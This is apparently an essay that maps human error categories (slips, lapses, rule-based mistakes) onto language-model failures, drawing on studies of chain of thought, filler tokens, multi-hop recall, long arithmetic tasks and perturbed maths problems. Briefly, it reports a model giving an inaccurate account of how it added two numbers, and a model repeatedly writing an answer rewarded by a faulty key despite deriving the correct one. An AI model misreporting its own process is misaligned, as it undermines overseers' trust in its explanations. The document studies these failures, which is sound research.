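Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems beyond this limit, and the range of problems depends on the number of steps. For an input of *n* tokens, steps proportional to log *n* add little. Steps proportional to *n* let a transformer simulate any machine with a finite set of states, and steps proportional to *n*² are enough to solve the road problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer by writing one token per step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

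The limit concerns depth, which is different from how hard people find a task. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, but tracking five cups through a long shuffle probably isn't, even though a patient child can do it. The proofs also apply to problems that grow without bound, so they don't show how many steps a particular model can manage on a short question.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps small transformers can track without writing down intermediate results. Their hardest task amounts to reading a list of rotations and naming the final orientation of an object that has 60 possible orientations. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got lists of up to 128 rotations right. Without writing, a two-layer network kept track of about the first 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110.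 When the researchers replaced a finished chain of thought with meaningless text, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, close to the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

A four-layer network can presumably handle 30 rotations by combining neighbouring ones in parallel and then combining the results. The number of lines in a written solution therefore overstates how many layers a direct answer needs.

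### How much large models can do without writing

The same researchers replaced the chain of thought with filler in four open reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the models still answered 13 to 33 per cent correctly, which was 52 to 60 percentage points lower than with the chain. The largest model scored highest without its chain. Larger models solved more problems directly, but the share of problems that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant across model sizes. On the harder AIME contest problems from 2024, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 percentage points.

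The depth limit does not explain all of this. He and colleagues also gave the rotation task to Qwen3 models in words, with tables showing what each rotation does. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3 per cent, even with only four rotations. But the models did equally badly on two related tasks that a single pass can solve in principle, so something else must have caused these failures, perhaps having to look up several entries in the tables.

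Predicting a program's output without running it also seems to require step-by-step work. In *SURGE*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025) found that GPT-4o was right on 60 per cent of a small set of Python programs when prompted directly and on 92 per cent with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 88 to 96 per cent. Both are 2024 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had little to gain from writing out its steps on these programs.

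Researchers also express the gap as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the model's time horizon in mathematics much higher with a chain of thought than without one. This agrees with the other evidence, but Anthropic redacted part of the passage and published no figures, so readers can't tell how long a problem the model can solve without a chain of thought.

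### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A filler token carries no information about the problem. The experimenter places a row of dots or a count such as "1 2 3 4 5" between the question and the answer, which gives the network more positions to compute at but no written results to build on. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from this. Several newer models do gain, as Brauer and colleagues found on four kinds of question:

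| Correct answers without → with filler (%) | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add to it | 54 → 72 | not given | not given |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Find a name, then a letter in it | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | not given |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more computation in parallel but don't increase the number of sequential steps it can take, which is limited by its number of layers. Brauer and colleagues read intermediate results from the network's internal states at each layer and position. In the equation task, these results formed in the same order across the layers with or without dots, and the dots only gave them more positions to occupy. When the model wrote out its working, each result appeared in its internal states just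 before the model wrote it down. The large gain from filler on equations is compatible with the limit on sequential steps, since these chains were short enough to fit within the layers. Anthropic likewise believes that Mythos Preview gets only limited help from filler, and that this hidden work must be almost entirely parallel.

Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the network processes the opening words of a question without access to the end of it. Unlike filler, a second copy of the question lets the network process those words again with access to the whole question. Baherwani and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with showing that recent models benefit from both repeated questions and meaningless filler. Repeating the question supplies no intermediate result, so it does not change the depth limit.

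Some of the gain from filler may not come from extra computation on the problem. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, and Qwen3-235B still improved. Those positions had no access to the numbers, so the multiplication can't have happened there. It is also hard to predict which filler will help. On multiplication, the types that helped this model most when the prompt had no examples hurt it when the prompt had ten. An experimenter who tries seventeen kinds of filler and reports the best one will overstate what the model can do, so the score without filler should stay as the baseline.

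### Recalling one fact through another

A language model can complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in a single pass, although the answer requires two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They built a partial stand-in for the network from features, which are units of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept. They used the stand-in to trace which features drove which others, then checked the result by altering the original network.

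The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although a shortcut that bypassed it was also active.

Shortcuts make recall scores hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess correctly without working out the year. Yang and colleagues removed questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

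Invented facts give better control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that were trained on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. This somewhat supports the comparison with skill, because the models could use a new fact in a direct answer only when they could combine it with a familiar one.

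The order of a model's layers may explain why it fails some questions that need two lookups. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Biran and others, who found that the connecting fact appears in early layers and the second lookup happens in later ones. When Biran and others copied a result from a late layer back into an earlier one, they corrected up to 66 per cent of previously wrong answers. The model had the knowledge, but the first result arrived too late for the layers that could use it.

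Three-step recall is harder. Brauer and colleagues report that Greenblatt measured 18 per cent accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, and 34 per cent with 300 counting tokens. They also tested DeepSeek V3 on adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable in its internal states but the total was missing, so teaching it more chemistry would not fix this kind of error.

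### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two main parallel paths in the network. A rough path added "something near 36" to "something near 60" and placed the sum near 92. A precise path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The paths combined to produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without either one carrying a digit.

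The last-digit step works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model reuses it in text that doesn't look like a sum. The same feature was active on a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active on a journal citation, where the volume number and the year before the journal's founding added up to the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

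This closely matches Rasmussen's account of skill. He thought skilled people were flexible because they had many automatic routines and could combine the ones that suited the occasion.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, not the one the researchers had traced. Rasmussen remarked that skilled people cannot describe how they control what they do. The model's reply looks like a case of this, though the model also gave a clear account of a different method.

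An experienced driver who recites the manual when asked how they change gear does something similar. But the driver once followed the manual, and nothing suggests that the network ever carried digits to produce its direct answers. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them separately, through the adjustment of its weights.

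A model's mistaken account of how it did one sum is weak evidence that its direct answers are skill-based. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published cases where it succeeded. The example also lacks a comparison with the rule-based level, where people can usually report the rules they use. To support the mapping, a model's explanations would have to be more accurate for learned procedures than for direct answers. If a model misdescribes both equally often, its errors can't be used to distinguish the two levels.

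### Training written steps away

As people practise a task, they come to perform it at lower levels. Rasmussen compared his levels to the psychologist Paul Fitts's three phases of learning a skill, which run from thinking about the task to doing it automatically. Researchers have produced a similar shift in language models. Deng and colleagues first trained a model to reason across its layers instead of in writing, by having it learn from another model that wrote out its steps. They later trained a model while gradually removing the written steps. Baherwani and colleagues report that a model trained with this second method scored over 50 per cent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with no visible reasoning.

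When a language model is trained to answer without writing out its steps, its performance resembles practised human skill in that the answer comes sooner and an observer can no longer read the working. But people develop skill by doing the task, while a model's weights stay fixed in use. Answering more sums doesn't make it any quicker at them, so someone has to train it deliberately to leave out the steps.

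Depth also limits what training can achieve. He and colleagues trained small networks to answer the rotation task directly, giving them the correct orientation at every position during training. Accuracy still collapsed at 16 rotations for the two-layer network and at 64 for the four-layer network, while an eight-layer network scored 89 per cent at 64. A pianist can practise a longer piece because each movement starts from where the last one left the hands, but a single pass has no such sequence to extend.

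Training also doesn't always find a direct solution when one exists. In experiments by He and colleagues on a related task that a shallow circuit can solve completely, networks learned only the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the items. This left four candidates, and the networks chose among them at random, with 25 per cent accuracy.

Another approach shortens the chain without removing it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes replacing ordinary written steps with a small number of abstract tokens that people cannot read. The model still produces tokens that later passes can use, so this is not a direct answer in the sense used here. According to He and colleagues' analysis, training can remove any step that does not rely on an earlier one, but once only dependent steps remain, shortening the chain further reduces accuracy.

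A practised driver can go back to following rules in an unfamiliar car. A model trained to answer directly may not keep its ability to work through problems in writing. An experimenter could test this by letting the retrained model write out its steps again and comparing its accuracy with the original model's.

### Where the likeness fails

Skill-based behaviour depends on familiarity, but a model can directly give a correct answer to a question that probably nobody has asked before, such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The parts of the question are familiar, so the direct answer still partly resembles skill-based behaviour. But Rasmussen's skilled workers use a conscious plan to order separate routines for a new occasion, whereas the network selects and combines the pieces within the forward pass.

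Some direct answers look more like short procedures. *A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February in one pass. Rasmussen would probably have called this rule-based if an operator had done it on paper.

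Direct answers least resemble skill-based performance in how the environment guides behaviour. A cyclist senses the road throughout the ride, but the input to a forward pass is fixed once the pass begins. Producing a long stretch of fluent, routine text may be closer to cycling, because each new token changes the input to the next pass. Even then, the model mostly responds to its own output, unless a person or program adds something new.

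These differences affect how an analyst should label a wrong direct answer. A network asked to track more rotations than its layers allow can't succeed by answering directly, so its error isn't a slip in Reason's sense. If its guesses vary from run to run, the repeated-run signature will make the failure look like a knowledge-based mistake, even though the same network may solve the problem every time when it can write out its steps. The analyst should run the problem again with written steps allowed. If accuracy rises from near chance to near perfect, the direct answers probably failed for lack of computational depth, which a vote among more direct answers won't add.

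## Testing for slips and lapses

A slip is a departure from a sound plan, so testing a language model for slips requires some reason to think the model had such a plan. The simplest way is to give it one. If the model still makes an error, poor planning can't be the cause, but a lack of ability can, as it was for the small networks that had too few layers.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total without writing out any working. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct replies are 40 and 25.

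The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

A small constant error rate would not produce so steep a decline. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

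ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of making no errors falls to about half after 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it does so after 693. A model whose chance falls below half within 15 turns must average about 95.5 per cent accuracy per turn or less, well short of its first-turn accuracy. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues checked whether the models lacked one of the component skills. When they asked only for lookups, or only for sums of two numbers, the models stayed almost perfect over long runs. When they gave the numbers directly and asked for a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster on the full task. The models seem to have difficulty keeping the total up to date while also looking things up.

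To find out why later turns were worse, the team rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier replies were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier errors would not automatically lower later scores. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no such drop. But all of these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the history contained more errors.

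Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its input, and a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. They note that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it. The nearest thing in Reason's account is perseveration, in which someone inappropriately repeats an earlier part of a sequence, as when an actor repeats a line. In the models, however, the tendency to be wrong persists, rather than a particular part of the sequence.

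With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. This may be because their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier replies. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect of earlier errors, so the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models may also matter.

Reasoning also let models handle more words in a single turn. None of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could reliably add up more than six words without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. Because these models date from 2025, the gap between answering directly and reasoning is now more informative than the word counts.

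Sinha and colleagues describe all these failures as errors of execution, a broader category than slips. In one experiment, they sampled several direct answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and took the majority. This should have removed most of the errors if they were independent slips, but it barely helped. The samples came from the same weights and the same error-filled history, and their errors seem to have been correlated.

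### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, through all the moves for twenty disks without an error.

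Each move came from a fresh call to the model. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the position that would result, and a program passed both to the next call. No prompt contained a long history, so self-conditioning could not build up.

For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

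*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

Around 1 in 1,000 short replies was wrong. At that rate, a lead of three lets through about one error in a billion moves. A lead of two would let through about one in a million, and the full run would fail more often than not. The program also threw away replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies.

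This all depends on the errors being largely independent. Before the full run, the team tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. At roughly 1 error in 1,000, each pass should have contained about ten errors. If a few hard steps had caused them, the same steps should have failed again. The absence of repeated errors is very close to what slips would produce across repeated runs.

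The errors were not fully independent, however. If they had occurred at random, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the full run. This happened much more often when the team counted long and badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few positions were much harder for the model than the rest. Repeated errors at one position look more like a flaw in how the model handles that input than like slips.

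Voting may have worked here and failed for Gemma because each call here started from a short, correct description and let the model write a few hundred tokens, while Gemma had to answer immediately with its own mistakes in its context. This is only a guess, since the two experiments used different models and tasks, but it would be easy to test by giving Gemma a history without mistakes and repeating the vote.

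### Capture by habit

Random error is only part of what Reason meant by a slip, which also includes strong habit intrusions. To find a counterpart to these in language models, researchers need cases where a model has worked out one answer but gives a different, well-learned one.

Anthropic described such a case in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. During training, the model was calculating the area of a triangle. It correctly derived 24 but wrote that the answer was 48. It noticed the discrepancy, worked the answer out again, got 24, and wrote 48 again. This went on for some time, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final response, the model derived 24 once more and gave 48 as the answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

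The cause in this case was a faulty answer key, so the training program had been giving the model a higher reward for 48. Anthropic's researchers traced the wrong answer back through the network and found that a feature promoting the output "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which translates internal activity into words, described the model as recognising a classic problem whose standard answer was 48.

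Anthropic revised this explanation in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, because thrashing also occurred where no answer key could have caused it. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises the card's examples, describes the model trying to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in a program but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, roughly 70 per cent less often than with Opus 4.6, and does not expect to see it much in ordinary use. The model usually recovers, but sometimes it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

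This looks very much like the error of Reason's bus driver on the familiar route, because the intruding response is familiar, complete and well formed. However, the driver was thinking about something else and said so at the inquest, whereas the model's text in the transcripts is almost entirely about the error. The error could also be read as a rule-based mistake, because a model that has learned "if this problem appears, answer 48" is applying a bad rule.

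Older experiments found a milder form of capture that affects many more answers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was likely English text, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. The procedure was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how probable the output was. McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. It did much better overall, but it was still more accurate when the right output was probable, and it used fewer tokens in those cases.

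These results fit Reason's view that frequency of past use shapes slips, but he thought it shaped rule-based mistakes too, so the results don't distinguish between the two. Answer thrashing is better evidence of slips because the model writes down the correct result first. But it is rare, and an analyst who looked for it in everyday failures would probably find none.

### Dropped instructions

A lapse is a failure of memory. During a task, a language model's memory is mostly its context, meaning the prompt and everything written since. A person can forget an intention on the way to the fridge, but an instruction stays in the context word for word unless the software deletes old text to make room. A model's lapse is therefore usually a failure to use an instruction that is still in its context.

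Sinha and colleagues found that a model kept an accurate running total for longer when they limited it to its most recent turns and deleted everything earlier. A person who forgot most of a task would be more likely to lose their place. Deleting earlier turns helps here because the running total needs only the latest figure, but in a task where turn 3 contains an instruction for turn 90, the model would lose that instruction.

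Omissions are nevertheless common in models' answers. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sorted about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets covering medicine, programming, tables and general reasoning. A language model compared each failed answer with a reference answer, or with other models' correct answers where these existed, and named the first major error. Of the 17 resulting categories, "missing required element" was the second most common, after errors of logical reasoning. The team read some of these cases themselves and found answers that dealt with only part of the question, left out a requested detail or ignored a constraint.

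*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* reports that omissions are the most common type of human error. The resemblance to models' errors is suggestive but doesn't establish that models have lapses. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not vary the length of the context, so we can't tell from their figures whether models drop more instructions as the text grows. Even in people, an omitted step can have several causes. A model may have misread the instruction or planned an answer that left no place for it, and either error would still be classed as an omission.

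A researcher could separate these origins with a few extra runs. Suppose a prompt asks for a report with prices in euros, and the model gives them in dollars after 30 pages of source material. The researcher can first have the model list its instructions before writing. If the list omits euros, the model missed the instruction. If the list includes euros but the report still uses dollars, the researcher can repeat the instruction just before the prices. A model that then switches to euros had the instruction but failed to use it at the right moment, which is about as close to a lapse as a model can come. Running the same prompt with 3, 30 and 300 pages of source material would show how much the distance between the instruction and the prices matters.

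Meyerson and colleagues avoided the problem by putting everything the model needed for a move into that move's prompt. A bedside checklist is the same remedy, and both work only if someone knows in advance what each step requires.

### When more attention does harm

Most slips come from paying too little attention, but Reason also described slips of overattention, which can happen when someone running downstairs two steps at a time thinks about their feet. The tables in *Human Error* list the omissions and repetitions that a badly timed check can cause, as well as reversals, in which a person undoes the steps they have already completed.

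Opus 4.6 showed something like a reversal when Anthropic tested it on AI research tasks. It kept revising programs that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process. Anthropic mentions this in a single line and doesn't say how often it happened. Sinha and colleagues saw a related problem when they told Qwen3 reasoning models to recheck the total on every turn. Rechecking barely helped, partly because the models made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

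Long answers are also worse on average. In the Hanoi experiment, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as short ones. Meyerson and colleagues interpret long replies as a sign that the model has misread the position and is already confused. This may be right, so the extra writing did not necessarily cause the errors.

The best-known evidence that reasoning itself can do harm is *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), in which Liu and colleagues tested language models on tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. In one, a person sees strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern and then judges whether new strings fit it. People often do this better by feel than by trying to state the pattern. On this task, o1-preview, which reasons in writing, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did without written reasoning.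 Other differences between the two models may explain part of that gap, but Liu and colleagues also found lower scores when they compared the same model with and without a chain of thought.

This is a real cost of reasoning, but I would be wrong to file it under slips, and so would anyone applying Reason's definitions.

A slip of overattention interrupts a routine that was going well. Here the model plans from the start to find an explicit rule, carries out that plan and fails because the method doesn't suit the task. This failure is a mistake, and the remedy is a different method, such as answering directly.

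### Errors on easy questions

If slips are common anywhere, they should be common on questions a model can plainly answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

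According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86 per cent. Given several chances, they got at least one right answer in every family.

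A score of 97 per cent can arise in two ways. The model might fail about 3 attempts in 100 on any question, which would make the failures good candidates for slips, since it has the ability and occasionally fails to use it. Or it might fail the same 16 questions every time and never miss the others, which would point to a gap or a bad rule. This second pattern is possible even if the model succeeds somewhere in every family, because it can manage three variants and always miss the fourth. Distinguishing the two patterns requires repeated runs on each question.

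Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This affects the 73 per cent share, because the exam over-represents whatever those models still found hard. Google says leading models have improved significantly on the exam over the past six months.

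Reason did count some errors of perception as slips. A train driver who is used to a particular signal being green may see green when the light is red, as happened before the Harrow disaster of 1952. The driver's eyes could tell the colours apart, but expectation overrode them. A model that miscounts mugs may have a more basic problem, if the network never encoded the steam clearly enough to use. That would be more like the broken sensors that van Paassen and colleagues classify separately.

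*HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. It excludes ambiguous questions so that wrong answers would reflect limits of perception and not a misunderstanding of the task. Models still showed consistent weaknesses. The filtering makes a faulty plan a less likely cause of these errors, but the results don't show whether the model failed to detect what was in the image or detected it and then wrote something else.

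An experimenter could look for the source of the error by cropping the photograph to a single mug and asking whether it is steaming. If the model is wrong about the cropped mug too, it probably can't detect the steam, and neither a vote nor more reasoning will help much. If it is right about each mug separately but wrong about the total, it detected the steam adequately but miscounted. If its answer matches what such pictures usually show, regardless of what this one shows, that would suggest capture by expectation, as with the train driver.

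### What can count as an intention

The first question in Reason's classification is whether there was a prior intention to act. If there wasn't, the act is involuntary and does not count as an error. Nobody knows whether a language model has intentions in the sense that a person does, so applying the classification to one requires an observable substitute for intention.

The user's instructions could be treated as the plan, but a departure from them can also be a rule-based mistake, the failure to apply a good rule. So the test needs some evidence that the model adopted the plan. Sinha and colleagues have this evidence, because the words in their task were random and a model could get the totals right only by following the instructions. The evidence from the Hanoi experiment is weaker than it looks. The prompt gave the strategy that models most often suggest when they aren't given one, so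 the correct moves could have come from the prompt or from the model's default strategy. An unusual strategy would have made a better test.

A plan that the model writes for itself could also serve as the intention against which slips are judged, but the written plan may have little influence on what follows. An experimenter can test this by editing the plan. For example, if a model writes that it will round every figure to two decimal places, the experimenter can change "two" to "three" before letting it continue. If the figures then have three decimal places in 98 runs out of 100, the written plan controls the output, and the two exceptions are good candidates for slips. If most runs still give two decimal places, something other than the written plan is in control, and calling those departures slips would attribute to the model an intention that did not control the output.

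The same test could settle how to classify the error in the triangle problem. An experimenter could change the model's working so that it ends in 30, then check the model's answer. If the model writes 30 on most runs, its answer normally depends on the working, and 48 was an intrusion. If it writes 48 regardless of the result in the working, it has a fixed response to that problem, and the error is better described as the use of a bad rule learned from a faulty answer key.

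## Testing for learned procedures and their misapplication

Saying that a language model erred by applying a bad rule assumes that the model has rules. In a control room, a rule is easy to identify because the operator can point to it in the manual. In a language model, a rule could be a circuit in the network, a solution template that the model writes out, or a set of instructions that it reads while it works.

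### Three candidates for a rule

For Rasmussen, a familiar situation calls up a rule, and people can pass the rule on as a recipe and usually report it.

A circuit is a group of connected parts in a network that together carry out a computation, such as the paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Networks can store procedures in this form. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), researchers first trained transformers on the output of simple algorithms. The abilities that later improved depended on which algorithm was used, and the researchers could locate the useful structures inside the network. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short initial period of training on such data improved later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics.

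But circuits fit Rasmussen's definition of a rule poorly. Haiku could not report how it had added the numbers, and nobody can give a model a circuit as a recipe. Circuits are closer to the practised routines that a rule puts in sequence.

A solution template is a sequence of steps that a model has learned to write when it recognises a type of problem. When asked for the probability that three people at a table sit together, the model counts all the possible groups, counts the groups that qualify, and divides the second number by the first. Templates fit the definition well because a familiar problem triggers them, they set the order of the work, and anyone can read the steps in the output, although these may not match the model's internal computation.

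The third candidate is the agent skill file. An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as by searching the web or running code, and a skill file contains instructions for one kind of job. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as an instruction document, any supporting material such as templates or scripts, and a set of conditions for when to use it. A skill file is almost exactly what Rasmussen meant by a recipe from someone else, and the agent can report it by quoting the file.

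Despite the name, an agent skill is a rule in Rasmussen's terms, because the agent reads the steps and follows them, like a learner driver with an instructor's list. Zhou and colleagues call skills the agent's "muscle memory", which would make them skill-based.

### Procedures met in training

If templates are recipes that models received from other people, we should be able to trace them to documents that show the method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this with two Cohere models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

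The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes, which nobody can afford to do millions of times. Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with an influence function,

−∇*f*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*.

Here ∇*L* describes how training on the document shifts the model's weights, ∇*f* describes how the weights affect the answer, and *H* describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights.

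For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For mathematical questions, the team found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although some intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show the method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope.

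The same documents also tended to influence different questions of the same type. This pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so shared wording is unlikely to explain it. Shared formatting did explain some of it.

Ruis and colleagues sampled only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, and didn't account for the later training on instructions. They also chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time. Their results are good evidence that models acquire procedures from other people's examples, but don't show what happens when a procedure doesn't fit the problem.

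### Choosing the wrong rule and misapplying the right one

In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models written rules of the form "if this, then that". In one test, the prompt contained three rules, only one of which applied to the question, and the model had to name a rule before using it. The team recorded a triggering error if the model named a rule that did not apply, and an execution error if it named the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion.

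The unsuitable rules were all valid for that kind of task, so a triggering error matches Reason's first form of rule-based mistake, applying a good rule where it does not fit. An execution error looks like a slip, because the model outputs a sound choice of rule and then does not follow it.

Triggering errors were common when the "if" part of a rule was long, as with a chain of family relationships or the conditions for a criminal charge, while execution errors were common when the condition was simple but the conclusion was unexpected. Sun and colleagues had changed the conclusions to false ones to stop models from answering from general knowledge. Under such a rule, a brother's daughter might be a grandmother. A model makes an execution error if it chooses this rule but then writes the usual answer, "niece".

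But some of these execution errors may not be slips. In a related test, models had to sort harmful text into categories using a rule that named the wrong category. GPT-4o followed the rule only 8 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no other rules, but 68 per cent when the prompt also contained two irrelevant ones. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo followed it every time. If GPT-4o could not carry out the rule, extra rules should not have helped, so it may have rejected the rule for contradicting what it had learned.

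All the models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. The method is still useful because naming the rule first lets the analyst see which rule was chosen and judge what follows against it.

### Changing the problem until the method fails

Experimenters have to infer most learned procedures from what a model does when the usual method stops working. Psychologists have long tested people this way. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars, A, B and C. After several problems that could all be solved with the formula B − A − 2C, he gave them jars holding 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised formula gives 42, but A − C gives 25. Many people who had practised the formula failed to find the easy solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

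Early tests of language models changed problems too little to show whether a model understood the procedure it was using. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, altered the names and numbers in primary-school word problems but kept the solution method the same. Such a change can expose a memorised answer, but a model that follows the right procedure without understanding it will still pass.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still solved one version but no longer worked on the other, which looked almost the same.

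| Correct answers (%) | Original | Same method works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94 | 95 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92 | 91 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 62 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 58 | 39 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21 | 8 | 6 |

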